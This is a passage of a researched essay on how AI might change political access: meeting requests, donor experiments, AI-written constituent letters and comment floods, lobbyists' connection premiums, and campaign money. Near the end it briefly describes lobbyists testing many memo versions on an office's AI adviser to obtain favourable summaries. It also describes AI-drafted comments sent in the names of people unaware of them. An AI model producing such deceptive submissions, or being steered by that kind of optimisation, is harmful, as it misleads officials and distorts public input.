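Congress has 535 voting members, no matter how many people want to meet them. Their aides take many of the meetings but also have other work, including casework, or helping constituents who have problems with federal agencies. Roll Call's *Casework strained to a breaking point, report says* (2026) describes this work as nearing a "boiling point", partly because understaffed agencies leave more problems for congressional offices to resolve.

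Suppose a legislator has ten half-hours a week for outside groups and receives 50 meeting requests, so one in five succeeds. If AI makes asking so easy that 500 requests arrive, the legislator still holds ten meetings, and one request in fifty succeeds. Reading the requests at three minutes each takes 25 hours a week instead of two and a half, and some of those hours may come from aides who would otherwise have been meeting people. Making requests easier to send can therefore reduce the total amount of access. An office could use its own AI to sort the requests, but the legislator would still have time for only ten meetings.

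A scheduler facing 500 requests needs a quick way to choose between them. A few words about who is asking may be enough.

### Donors and constituents

Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, report a field experiment from the summer of 2013. CREDO Action, a liberal group with about 3.5 million members, wanted cosponsors for a bill to ban a chemical. It emailed the schedulers of 191 House members, all from one party, to ask for half an hour with the member or, failing that, a senior aide. In each district, about a dozen of the group's supporters, all of whom had donated to political campaigns, had agreed to attend. The group called these supporters donors in a random third of the emails and constituents in the rest.

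| Who met the group | Described as constituents | Described as donors | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member | 2.4% | 7.8% | 0.07 |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.006 |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.005 |
| Anyone from the office | 43.3% | 48.4% | 0.26 |

The word "donors" had little effect on whether an office agreed to a meeting, but a clear effect on the seniority of the person who came. Five of the 64 offices in the donor group offered a meeting with the legislator, compared with three of the other 127. These numbers are small and the gap could be due to chance, but the evidence is stronger when chiefs of staff and legislative directors are included.

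The emails did not say that the supporters had given money to the member contacted. Kalla and Broockman therefore expect that people who hand over large cheques in person do at least as well. The experiment can't show why offices responded as they did. A member might hope for a donation, or assume that donors know or care more about the issue than other constituents do.

It also shows very little about votes, because the bill never came to one. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups. Several offices that had ignored the emails cosponsored it anyway, so even a meeting with a member may not have changed anything.

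AI could easily have written these emails, and after enough attempts it might also have found that the word "donor" helped. But a tenants' association with no donors can't honestly use that word, and an office can check the claim against federal records, which list larger contributors by name.

#### A test in local government

A later experiment found no advantage for donors. In May 2019, researchers emailed council members in 1,392 municipalities across five large states, asking for copies of all the emails each had received in the past week. The sender claimed to be either a frequent voter or a frequent political donor. Self-described donors were 1.2 percentage points less likely to get a reply, a difference well within the range of chance. The results make a donor advantage of more than about four points unlikely. Citing the state's freedom of information law raised the reply rate by nine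 points.

The requests in the two experiments differed. A meeting takes up a senior person's time and the office can refuse it, whereas a records request mostly takes up a clerk's time and the law usually requires an answer. Staff sent about 61 percent of the replies, and council members sent 28 percent. A stranger who asks to read a week of a politician's email may also be unwelcome, whether or not the stranger donates to campaigns.

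Officials still have some discretion over records requests. Fisman, Malatinszky and Yegen (2026), in *Electoral Incentives and Government Transparency*, found that in places with high corruption, state and city agencies refused and delayed more requests shortly before elections. Officials seem to use their discretion when the answer could hurt them. A donor's routine request may have offered the council members too little to be worth special treatment. The municipal result is a good reason not to assume that donors get favours everywhere, but it is weak evidence about who gets to meet a committee chair.

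### Letters that nobody had to write

People without donors or contacts can instead get many voters in a district to write to their legislator. The letters suggest that voters there care about a bill, and this can persuade the legislator to pay attention to it without meeting anyone.

The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner describe a test of whether AI could imitate such letters in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. In 2020, they had students write letters on six issues, such as gun control and taxes, and gave these as examples to GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. They then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by the model, to about 7,200 state legislators. The model's emails got replies only about two percentage points less often than the students'. Response rates were almost identical on gun control and health, and about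 four points lower for the model on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

Some legislators noticed problems in the letters. One came from a "Rebecca Johnson" who claimed to be a single father, and many lacked the local details that real constituents mention. Legislators from very small districts said they could spot a fake from the name alone. A current model given a few facts about the district would make far fewer of these mistakes, although it would still need a believable name. The experiment measured replies, which don't show whether a letter changed anyone's mind.

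The larger problem, as the reader of Schneier's blog pointed out, is that a letter is weaker evidence of concern once it takes no effort to write. Suppose one constituent in ten cares strongly about a bill. If a letter takes an hour to write, perhaps 20 percent of those people and 0.5 percent of everyone else write one. An office with 10,000 constituents then receives 245 letters, of which 200, or 82 percent, come from people who care strongly.

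Now suppose an AI delegate drafts the letter and its owner only has to press a button to send it. Perhaps 60 percent of those who care strongly do so, and 30 percent of the others. The office gets 600 letters from the first group and 2,700 from the second, so the first group's share of letters falls to 18 percent, not far above its 10 percent share of constituents. The office also has more than 13 times as many letters to read. A letter's content can still be valuable. If a nurse truthfully explains how a new rule would close her clinic, it doesn't matter much who typed the explanation.

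In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on its rules for internet providers, many of them fake. Kreps and Kriner note that the manipulation was easy to detect because only 6 percent of the comments were unique and seven texts made up 38 percent of the total. AI can now word every comment differently.

#### Gas heaters in California

In June 2025, the board that regulates air quality around Los Angeles voted seven to five to reject a plan to put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 comments against the plan through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times report, adds that the agency usually receives only a handful of comments on an agenda item. The agency's security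 team contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who responded, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it.

The headline goes further than the evidence. It is unclear how the campaign used AI, and five answers are far too few to estimate how many comments were fake. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board, but its members had plenty of other reasons to vote no. Almost 40 local governments opposed the plan, according to the consultant who ran the campaign, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. In the Orange County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling*, two board members who opposed the plan credited the people who spoke out. They counted more than 250 speakers against it, whereas the Los Angeles Times put total attendance at about 250, including supporters.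 Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reports that the board then voted 7–4 to look at milder options, citing cost and strain on the electric grid.

The San Francisco Bay Area had a similar dispute in 2026. A software company that uses AI sent at least 85 letters to the regional air regulator, which was considering a rule to replace gas water heaters with electric ones. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the company. The regulator's staff noted the local opposition and recommended a one-year delay. Green (2026) found in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that the oil company Chevron had given the council about $150,000 in the quarter when the council campaigned against the rule. The council did not answer questions about what the money was for.

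Neither case proves that AI-written comments changed a decision, though both make it plausible. They also suggest that such campaigns are likely to work best on local boards that rarely hear from anyone, where eighty-five letters can look like a public outcry. A congressional office would probably not notice eighty-five letters.

### What offices may ask for instead

Officials who stop trusting written messages can ask for something harder to produce. In April 2026, the Irish office that hears appeals about access to environmental information stopped accepting them by email. People must now use an online form or the post, and each appeal still costs €50. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) quotes internal messages about long, AI-written appeals in which staff risked missing the complaint. The form's word limit helps with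 length, but one official pointed out that people could paste AI text into it, and another worried about people who find online forms difficult.

Limits on the number of submissions would not have solved this problem. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) distinguishes more requests from more complex ones, and argues that rate limits are unlikely to help with complexity. The study documents 84 cases in eleven jurisdictions. In nearly nine out of ten of these cases, a model wrote the text and a person sent it (Scully and Henderson, *Building the Canals Before the Flood*, 2026). For example, supporters of a go-kart track in Sydney used AI to help make 3,682 submissions to the city council, whose previous record for a planning application was 800.

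Checking identities would therefore solve only part of the problem. It would stop a company from sending letters in the names of people who have never heard of the letters, but the go-kart enthusiasts were presumably real people and would all have passed the check.

A personal visit is better evidence that someone cares, because AI can't make the visit for them. But visiting is much easier for people who live near the office and can take the day off. Kreps and Kriner suggest opinion polls and more town meetings. The survey experiment in New Mexico gives some reason to think polls would work, though large ones are expensive. An office might also call a union or trade association it has dealt with for years and ask what its members think, which would make long-standing relationships more valuable.

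Scully and Henderson, who work for an organisation that promotes public participation, object to fees and narrower channels because these also shut out people who can now express themselves with AI's help. They want offices to try software that looks for positions shared by people who usually disagree. Ten thousand letters making the same point would count as one view. Somebody would have to invent many different kinds of constituent to fool the software, and Scully and Henderson rely on checks of where messages come from to prevent that.

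All this weakens the part of the levelling view that depends on AI delegates writing to politicians. The groups that benefit most may be those that send mass AI-written mail before offices learn to discount it. Later groups would face the new hurdles, and their letters would have less influence, even if their members were real and sincere.

### From no contacts to 125 supporters

The experience of ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, suggests that access is less scarce than the American experiments imply. In late 2024, it began approaching members of the UK's parliaments with no contacts there and about three full-time staff on this work. By 5 May 2026, it had held more than 160 meetings, and 125 parliamentarians had signed a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Of these, 93 were at Westminster and the rest were in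 the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The figures come from an Effective Altruism Forum assessment co-written by lgonza, whose organisation works with ControlAI, a conflict of interest disclosed in the assessment.

About 48.5 percent of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. If that rate applied to 160 people, about 78 signed after a meeting and nearly 50 signed before one or without one. Most of the meetings were with the politicians themselves. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes giving 140 first briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and only 14 to their staff alone. These figures count only meetings that were held, so they leave out failed requests.

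The difference from CREDO's experience is probably due partly to the country. British parliamentarians often have only two to five staff, so a visitor has fewer people to go through to reach them, and 35 percent of the parliamentarians García Martínez briefed were members of the unelected House of Lords. In the United States, ControlAI's small team met staff from more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months, but only 18 members of Congress.

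Constituents' emails produced far less direct support than meetings did. ControlAI's British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails to politicians, which lgonza estimates led directly to between five and ten signatures. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature, whereas meetings produced about one signature for every two held. The emails may also have made politicians more willing to meet, so this comparison may somewhat understate their effect. Mass letter-writing has had better results elsewhere. In a campaign that Friends of the Earth began in 2005, around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs in support of a climate law. A motion backing it was signed by 412 MPs, and the law passed in 2008. But a coalition of more than 100 groups backed the campaign, and signing such a motion commits an MP to very little.

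#### Which parts needed a person

Three people working for sixteen months put in roughly 7,000 hours. If each of the 160 meetings took two people two hours, including travel, meetings took up about 640 hours, or 9 percent of the total. Much of the rest must have gone on choosing whom to approach, writing to them, chasing replies, preparing and following up. AI can already do a lot of this. Some of the time went on attending debates and helping supporters speak out, where a person may be harder to replace. Still, getting a first meeting with a politician who has time to spare seems to depend more on skilled work than the scarce-access view implies.

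The meetings themselves are harder to automate. García Martínez compares them to tennis, because the briefer has to notice when a listener is losing interest and change approach immediately. At one meeting, an MP offered to queue for coffee, and García Martínez said no in order to save time. A colleague accepted and explained afterwards that people who rush through their talking points look as if they want to sell something and leave.

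Some meetings took place online rather than in person, and an AI system could probably answer most of the questions well. But a politician who wants an explanation from an AI can open a chatbot without giving half an hour to a campaign group. ControlAI was also asking politicians to sign a statement that mentions human extinction, and several staff and MPs had said nobody would sign it. Before taking that risk, a politician would reasonably want to know who was asking and whether those people would still be around if signing went badly.

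ControlAI's first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing it to their colleagues, and meetings became easier to get. Better emails might have brought the campaign to that stage sooner, but the introductions came from people who had already met ControlAI's staff.

ControlAI's access was mostly to politicians with little control over what Parliament does. Government records show at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. MPs who backed the campaign have proposed an amendment that would create emergency powers to shut down AI systems, but the Commons had not considered it when lgonza wrote. The method may not work for everyone at once, because fifty groups using AI to copy it would compete for the same half-hours of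 politicians' time.

### Three days in Austin

Groups with money can also get hours of an aide's attention without competing for meetings at the office. In May 2026, the ITI Institute, a non-profit affiliated with a technology trade association, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas, for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with companies including Google, Nvidia and Dell. The aides included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI and the legislative directors of two Democrats who help lead their party's work on it (Shaw, 2026, *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*).

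Four days after the aides returned, two House members published a 269-page draft bill that would stop states from passing new AI regulations for three years, a pause the industry wanted. The draft would also require large AI developers to undergo safety audits twice a year. A bill that long takes more than four days to write, so the trip probably doesn't explain most of its contents. But members publish drafts to invite changes, and the companies had just spent three days with people who would help decide which changes to accept.

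The institute's trip to Texas took up three eight-hour days for twelve congressional aides. That is 288 hours of staff time, as much as 576 of the half-hour meetings CREDO had asked for. AI could have chosen the aides and planned the programme, but the institute would still have needed money for the trip and companies that aides would fly to Texas to visit.

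## Relationships and trust

The companies in Austin spent three days getting to know a dozen congressional aides. A lobbyist who had worked with those aides could have phoned them. Clients pay more for lobbyists with such ties, and this connection premium is the best available measure of how scarce relationships are. It is harder to work out what the clients are buying and whether AI could supply any of it.

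### What a connection costs

No public record lists which lobbyists know which legislators, so Bertrand and colleagues used campaign donations as a stand-in. They counted each of the 37,000 lobbyists in their data as connected to the politicians whose campaigns the lobbyist had personally donated to. The median donation was $500. The measure misses many real ties, and it picked up only 52 percent of the people on a newspaper's list of lobbyists and consultants close to the Republican congressman John Boehner. But lobbyists did not systematically give more to committee chairs, which they probably would have done if the donations were mainly an investment.

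The study also examined what lobbyists did when legislators changed committees. If a congresswoman moves to the defence committee, a health lobbyist who knows her should keep working on health if he mainly sells expertise, but take up defence if he mainly sells his acquaintance with her. Lobbyists tended to follow the legislators they were connected to. The overlap between a legislator's new subjects and a lobbyist's new subjects was 17 to 77 percent higher for connected pairs, depending on the controls used. The study found no such pattern when the two belonged to different parties.

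Connections also affected fees. Outside lobbying firms must report what each client paid and which lobbyists did the work. Other things equal, clients paid 8 to 10 percent more when someone on the team had a connection to a politician who handled one of the issues, but only 3 to 5 percent more when the team included a specialist in one of the issues. The average report was worth $63,200, so a connection added at least $5,056. A typical lobbyist worked on at least 23 reports a year, which makes the connection worth over $116,000 a year. This generously assumes a relevant connection on every report, but it uses low estimates of both the premium and the number of reports. Clients can hardly be paying that much for the donation itself, since almost any lobbyist can afford $500.

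Bertrand and colleagues also cite research on former Senate aides who became lobbyists, whose revenue fell by 20 percent when the senator they had worked for left office. Their knowledge of policy didn't change when the senator left, so it can't explain the fall.

### Why expertise still matters

A legislator who wants reliable information should listen to people with opposing biases, because each has a reason to expose the other's exaggerations. Bertrand and colleagues tested whether legislators do this by looking at their connections to lobbyists from the other party. About 17 percent of the non-specialists connected to a legislator came from the other party, and the share among specialists was about nine percentage points higher. If legislators were only trading favours, they would have no reason to cross party lines more often for specialists, so some of these contacts probably carry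 information. But specialists from the other party made up only 7.6 percent of the average legislator's connected lobbyists, while non-specialists from the legislator's own party made up 59 percent.

The small premium for specialists is weaker evidence against the value of thinking than it looks. The researchers called lobbyists specialists if at least a quarter of their work each year, by value, was on the same issue. This measures how narrow their work is, not how good they are at it. A brilliant strategist who divides their work evenly among ten issues would count as a non-specialist. The client may also employ its own experts and send the lobbyist to present their work.

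The study also tested whether expertise was worth more when the lobbyist had connections too, and found no sign that it was. This is only weak evidence against the idea that access and analysis are complements, because the measure of expertise was so rough.

The premium companies pay for people with connections doesn't show that connections change laws. A company might hire a senator's old friend only because a rival has hired another of the senator's friends.

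### Through the revolving door

Later research mostly supports the view that clients pay for ties to particular people. Strickland (2023), in *The contingent value of connections*, matched lists of legislators and lobbyists in the American states from around 1949 to 2009. Few states publish lobbyists' incomes in a usable form, so he compared numbers of clients. By the end of the 1980s, former legislators had more than twice as many clients as other lobbyists, on average. Their advantage grew in most states, but more slowly where many legislators were leaving office, since a contact who has left office can no longer vote on bills.

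Egerod and McCrain (2018), in *Lobbyists as Government Employees*, studied lobbyists who moved into government. In the first half of 2017, 35 lobbying firms lost at least one employee to the Trump administration. If those employees had mainly contributed their skill, the firms should have earned less without them. Instead, their revenue rose by 21 percent relative to firms with no such departures, and by 65 percent relative to firms whose staff left a few months later. The two estimates are far apart, the sample of firms is small, and the connections were to government agencies rather than Congress. Still, skill alone doesn't easily explain why revenue rose after the firms lost an employee's labour and gained a former colleague in government.

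*Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) reports that most researchers attribute former officials' value to their connections, but it cites a 2025 paper by Emery and Faccio that argues the opposite. It also cites evidence that companies which employ former members of Congress receive more favourable tax and regulatory treatment. Such treatment is closer to an effect on policy than a fee is, but these companies may also be better at politics in other ways that could explain it.

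Governments can pass laws that make connections less valuable. By December 2025, forty states restricted lobbying by former officials, most commonly through a cooling-off period. Fisman and colleagues found that these laws cut the share of departing state legislators who became lobbyists within two years from 9.4 percent to about 4 percent. But the laws also made a political career less attractive. Fewer new candidates ran, particularly moderates, and the share of candidates who ran unopposed rose by 9.4 percentage points from 31 percent. If AI made analysis easy for everybody to get while connections stayed scarce, stricter cooling-off laws would be an obvious response, and they would probably have the same side effects.

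### Gatekeepers

In 2006 Boehner, who later became Speaker of the House, wrote that many of the lobbyists who visited members' offices were "complete mysteries to us". Without long-standing personal relationships, he argued, members could not tell which ones were honest. In *Lobbyists as Gatekeepers*, Hirsch, Kang and colleagues theorize that lobbyists sell a solution to this problem. They argue that politicians mainly lack time to check whether a request is in their interest. A lobbyist can check for them, but his approval is useful only if he sometimes turns clients away.

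In a simplified version of their model, requests to a senator range evenly from 0 to 100 in merit, and she wants to grant only those above 60. The average request scores 50, so if she can't check them, she refuses them all. Each granted request is worth $100,000 to the client. A lobbyist who cares only about money will represent anyone who can pay, so his clients' requests also average 50 and she learns nothing from his endorsement.

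Now suppose the lobbyist used to work for the senator, and that helping a bad request succeed would bother him as much as losing $5,000 for each point it scored below 60. No client will pay him more than $100,000, so he refuses any request that scores below 40. The requests he brings average 70, and the senator can reasonably grant them without checking. Some are still bad, but he has saved her much of the work. In the full model, a lobbyist with a stronger personal tie can charge more for using it, because he uses it less often.

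Hirsch and colleagues tested the theory on lobbyists for foreign governments, who must disclose exactly whom they contact. The data covered 108 lobbying firms, 88 governments and more than 13,000 contacts with Congress between 2007 and 2010. Lobbyists were more likely to contact legislators politically close to them. But among pairs in contact, the closer the two were politically, the fewer clients the lobbyist brought. One would expect the opposite if lobbyists simply sold their friends' time to anyone who paid. The pattern reversed for the few pairs who were furthest apart, nearly all of them from opposing parties.

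The evidence on fees is weaker. Fees were higher for contacts with politically close legislators, but this difference faded after adjusting for the characteristics of the lobbying firms. A larger premium for authoritarian governments remained after the adjustment. This fits the theory, since a legislator has more reason to want somebody to vouch for a dictatorship than for a democracy. However, the study measured political closeness rather than friendship, and only 14 of the 2,896 pairs in contact were a former aide and the legislator they had worked for.

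If the theory is right, a well-connected lobbyist's value wouldn't grow in proportion to the number of cases AI let him prepare. Suppose he could prepare cases for fifty clients instead of ten. If he brought all fifty to the same senator, she would have less reason to think he had been selective, so his approval would help each client less.

AI in the senator's own office could do more to reduce the premium. She relies on the lobbyist because checking a client's claims takes time. In the researchers' examples, the merit of a request depends on facts such as how many jobs in her state a rule would destroy. If an aide with a good AI system could establish such facts in ten minutes, she would have less need for someone to vouch for the client. She might still want someone she trusted to tell her whether the client would keep its side of a bargain.

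### The parts of a relationship

Bertrand and colleagues suggest that connected lobbyists may know a legislator's constituency deeply, have built up trust and credibility, or both. Trust rests partly on a record of reliability, partly on an exchange of favours, and partly on the legislator's power to punish a lobbyist who lets her down. AI would affect these three bases of trust very differently.

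Knowledge is the easiest part to automate. Much of what a lobbyist knows about a congresswoman's district is public, including its largest employers, its voting history and what she has promised at town meetings. An AI system could compile a detailed profile of every member of Congress and update it daily. It would have more trouble learning the priorities that members have expressed in private. Strickland regards knowing these as the special advantage of former legislators. AI might infer some of them from a member's votes and speeches, but it would probably miss a senator's private opposition to a bill she supports in public.

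Lobbyists need time as well as accuracy to build a record of reliability. Suppose half the lobbyists who approach an office are always accurate and the other half mislead it with one claim in five. An aide who checks ten claims from a new lobbyist and finds them all correct can be about 90 percent sure that the lobbyist is always accurate. AI could speed this up by helping honest newcomers avoid mistakes and aides check more claims.

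But it could also make a good record easier to fake. A dishonest group might use AI to get ten small matters exactly right so that the office would believe it about a large one. If all the dishonest lobbyists did this, the aide would learn nothing from ten correct claims and would be back at 50 percent. She would then have to rely on people whose behaviour she had seen when a lot was at stake, and a newcomer can't build such a record quickly.

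Reciprocity means that each side has done things for the other and expects more. An AI system can keep track of favours and suggest the next one, but somebody must have something to give. AI makes favours that consist of work, such as drafting an amendment overnight, much easier to do. But it makes them easier for everyone, so a senator who can get the same draft from a dozen groups, or from her own software, will feel less grateful for it. Favours that require something other than work from the giver, such as publicly defending her during a scandal, should keep their value.

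The power to punish may be the hardest part of a relationship to replace. Suppose a lobbying firm has a connection to a senator worth $116,000 a year for ten years, and would lose it if she caught the firm lying. If there is a 50% chance that she would find out about a lie, the expected loss is $580,000, ignoring interest, so a lie that would earn the firm $200,000 isn't worth telling. The senator can therefore trust the lobbyist without thinking he is a good person, as long as she knows he has a lot to lose.

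An AI agent has no career to lose, so an office that stops listening to it punishes nobody if its owner can rename it and start again next week. The owner can solve this by staking its own reputation, which is easier for a company that has lobbied for thirty years than for an unknown group. A new group could also pay a respected person to vouch for the AI's work, as an auditor signs a company's accounts. Automation would make a lobbyist's research cheap, but not that person's endorsement. Firms such as Locke, which uses both AI agents and human lobbyists, may be moving toward having people vouch for an AI's work.

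Relationships are therefore mostly not limited by cognition. AI could give an outsider much of an insider's knowledge, perhaps enough to make a first meeting go well. After that, trust would still depend on what the outsider did over several years and on what both sides had to lose. The connection premium could fall if clients are mostly paying for knowledge. Nobody can tell from fees alone how much of the premium pays for knowledge and how much for trust, because when a senator retires, a lobbyist's knowledge of her and her trust in him both become worthless.

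### An adviser in the office

A legislator might not need to trust a lobbyist if she could trust an AI system, but many offices can't yet use the best ones. McDaniel (2026), in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, reports that Senate offices have chatbots like ChatGPT but aren't authorised to use the more advanced tools at the centre of the AI safety debate. Larreal (2026), in *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI*, describes Democrats who want their party to use AI in political messaging, but letting software write a social media post takes much less trust than letting it recommend a vote.

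People can also like an adviser without following its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants made a decision about a donation, some after discussing it with a language model, some after discussing it with another person, and some without any discussion. They preferred the model's advice to the human advice, but the three groups made similar donations. Only 64 percent of those with a human adviser believed that they were talking to a human, but limiting the analysis to that 64 percent did not change the donation results. A decision about one's own generosity is very different from a question about banking law, where a senator may have no opinion to start with. The experiment is mainly a reason not to treat surveys of trust in AI as evidence of its influence.

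Who supplied the system would also matter. According to *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), language models are less persuasive when people think they are politically biased. This would handicap an adviser supplied by the banks more than a general-purpose system that the office had chosen itself.

An office's own AI system could also build a track record quickly. A lobbyist might make twenty claims a year that an aide has time to check, whereas the system could answer twenty checkable questions in a morning. After a few months, the staff would have far more evidence about its accuracy than about any lobbyist's. That evidence would be good for routine questions but much weaker for a bill to regulate AI companies, because the system's developer has an interest in the answer. The developer can also replace the model overnight, and nobody can be sure that the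 new version is as reliable as the old one.

Legislators want an AI adviser because they lack expertise, which also makes its advice hard to check. An aide who needs to ask a model about pension law can't reliably spot a subtle mistake in the answer. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), which compared commercial models' reasoning with the official justifications for Romanian bills, uses the term "cascading bounded rationality" for the way failures build up when the politician, the model and whoever evaluates the model all have limited abilities.

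If legislators came to trust an AI adviser, the company behind it would control much of that relationship. A lobbyist has ties to a few legislators and loses them when those legislators leave. A company whose model advised hundreds of offices could influence all of them with one change to the model, and it would keep that position after every election. The offices could punish the company by cancelling their contracts, but this threat would weaken as they came to depend on the system. A legislature could keep more control by choosing the models itself, recording their answers and regularly comparing advice from competing companies.

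Lobbyists would adapt by trying to persuade the AI adviser. A lobbyist can't rehearse with the senator, but if he knows which model her office uses, he can test a thousand versions of a memo on it and send the one it summarises most favourably. This would be cheap for anyone, since it takes only computing time and some ingenuity. The office could make it harder by keeping its choice of model and its instructions secret, but then lobbyists with a friend on the staff who could tell them would again have an advantage.

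## Money

A group with no contacts on a senator's staff can still spend money, and American law gives it three main ways to do so. It can contribute a limited amount to a candidate's campaign. It can spend unlimited amounts on its own advertising about a candidate, as long as it doesn't coordinate with the campaign. It can also hire lobbyists. Lobbying fees aren't part of the money lever, but much of the research on what political money achieves is about them.

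OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, estimated that the 2024 federal elections cost almost $16 billion, of which outside groups spent about $4.5 billion. It put spending on federal lobbying at about $4.4 billion in 2024. A political action committee (PAC), which typically pools donations from a company's managers or a union's members, may give a candidate at most $5,000 per election. A super PAC can spend without limit but can't give to candidates.

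Automating strategic reasoning can affect money's political influence only by changing what each dollar achieves or how much people want to spend, because a $5,000 contribution costs $5,000 with or without AI.

### Why so little?

The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year and regulates most of the economy, so $16 billion for an election is surprisingly little. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle in 1972, when campaigns spent about $200 million. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) found that the puzzle remained. In 2000, defence contractors and people associated with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties, while the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts.

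Sugar is an even more extreme case. Ansolabehere and colleagues cite an estimate suggesting that the House would have voted 210–203 to end the sugar subsidy in 1985 if the industry had made no contributions. Instead, the subsidy survived 267–146. The industry contributed $192,000, and the subsidy was worth more than $5 billion to it over five years.

Companies spent less on politics than they would have if political money earned that much. Of the 500 largest American companies, 40 percent had no PAC. The average PAC contribution was $1,700, when the limit was $10,000 over two years, and only 4 percent of contributions came close to the limit.

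Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that most contributions are more like gifts to charity than investments. About 21 million people gave an average of $115 each in the 2000 elections, and none could have expected a subsidy in return. Even top executives at large corporations gave only about 0.05 percent of their pay, close to the share of national income that went to campaigns.

Interest groups give more to committee chairs and party leaders, which suggests they expect something in return. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 studies of whether contributions affect votes in Congress. In three out of four tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or appeared to reduce support for the donor's position. They also analyzed House members' scores from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group that rates members from 0 to 100 on how often they vote its way. In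 the simplest version of the analysis, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a change of at most two points, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican was associated with a change of more than 30. When they compared members only with their own records in other years, the effect of contributions disappeared.

This is good evidence that contributions rarely change votes, but they may change the text of bills. McKay's research on the Affordable Care Act found that contributions predicted amendments better than votes. A donor who has paid for a small change in committee doesn't need any legislator to vote differently on the floor.

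The evidence also predates super PACs, which began in 2010. Ansolabehere and colleagues argued that interest groups had little leverage because a politician who turned down their money could raise more from individuals. In the average House race in the 1990s, the two main candidates together spent $810,000. Even after inflation, a super PAC with $100 million could match that in dozens of races at once, and small donors can't easily replace or counter so much money in a few weeks. The threat of such spending may influence a legislator even if the super PAC never spends the money.

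### A return of 22,000 percent

Lobbying seems to have earned a very high return in one case. In the early 2000s, American companies could postpone US tax on foreign profits by leaving the money abroad. The American Jobs Creation Act of 2004 gave them one chance to bring it home at a tax rate of at most 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) found that companies which had lobbied for this tax break saved more than $220 for every dollar they spent on lobbying.

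Perry (2009), in *$283M Lobbying Cost; $62B Benefit; ROI = 22,000%*, quotes the calculation from the paper. The researchers identified 93 companies that had lobbied for the provision. Together they spent $282.7 million on lobbying and saved $62.5 billion. All 476 companies whose accounts gave enough detail saved about $88.6 billion in total, but most of them had not lobbied for the provision.

The other 383 companies saved roughly $26 billion without any lobbying that the researchers could identify. These savings are the main reason not to treat 22,000 percent as the return on another dollar of lobbying, since a change in the tax code benefits everyone who qualifies, whether or not they helped pay for the campaign.

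The University of Kansas announcement *Tax lobbying provides 22,000 percent return to multinational firms, KU researchers find* (2009) reports that the drug company Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million on lobbying and saved more than $2 billion in taxes. The 22,000 percent figure treats savings like these as entirely the result of lobbying. If the other 92 companies' lobbying would have succeeded without Lilly's, Lilly would have saved the same amount without lobbying, and its spending earned no return. If Lilly's lobbying raised the chance of success by one percentage point, it was worth about $20 million, or $2.35 for each dollar spent.

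It also compares the tax companies paid with what they would have paid to bring the same money home at the full rate. Many would probably have left the money abroad, so their real saving was smaller.

The choice of law also affects the estimate. The researchers picked this one because companies had to disclose exactly how much money they brought home, which makes the benefit unusually easy to measure. But the lobbying for it also succeeded, and luck helped. *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004* (Chen, Gunny and Ramanna, 2014) explains that large budget deficits had made a corporate tax cut politically difficult until Congress moved to repeal an export subsidy that the World Trade Organization had ruled illegal. The repeal freed about $50 billion, and lobbyists competed to suggest what to do with it.

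A few years later, many similar companies, including Cisco, Microsoft and Apple, joined a coalition called the Win America Campaign to ask for a second tax holiday, but they failed. The Center for Public Integrity (2011) reported that the coalition and its members had spent millions of dollars and won 73 cosponsors in Congress by October 2011. Treasury & Risk's *Repatriation tax break effort ends* (2012) reports that the coalition gave up the following year, after spending $760,000 of its own money.

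Adding a few million dollars to the original $282.7 million would barely change the return. But the expected return on lobbying also depends on how many campaigns that looked equally promising at the start went on to fail. If nine such campaigns failed for each one that succeeded, and all cost the same, the return would fall from $220 per dollar to $22.

### What another dollar earns

Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the return on additional spending. Companies with the most cash abroad had the most reason to lobby, but they would also save the most tax even if their lobbying did nothing. The researchers therefore looked for something that affected how much a company lobbied but not how much cash it had abroad. They chose the ideology of the member of Congress who had received the most money from the company's PAC in the past, because a company with a conservative ally should need less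 lobbying to win that ally's support for a tax cut.

One study found that for the median company, an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with about $32 million less tax. The estimate is meant as an upper bound. The most important question is how much the lobbying improved the chance that Congress would pass the tax break. Comparing the companies can't directly answer this, because they all got the same break.

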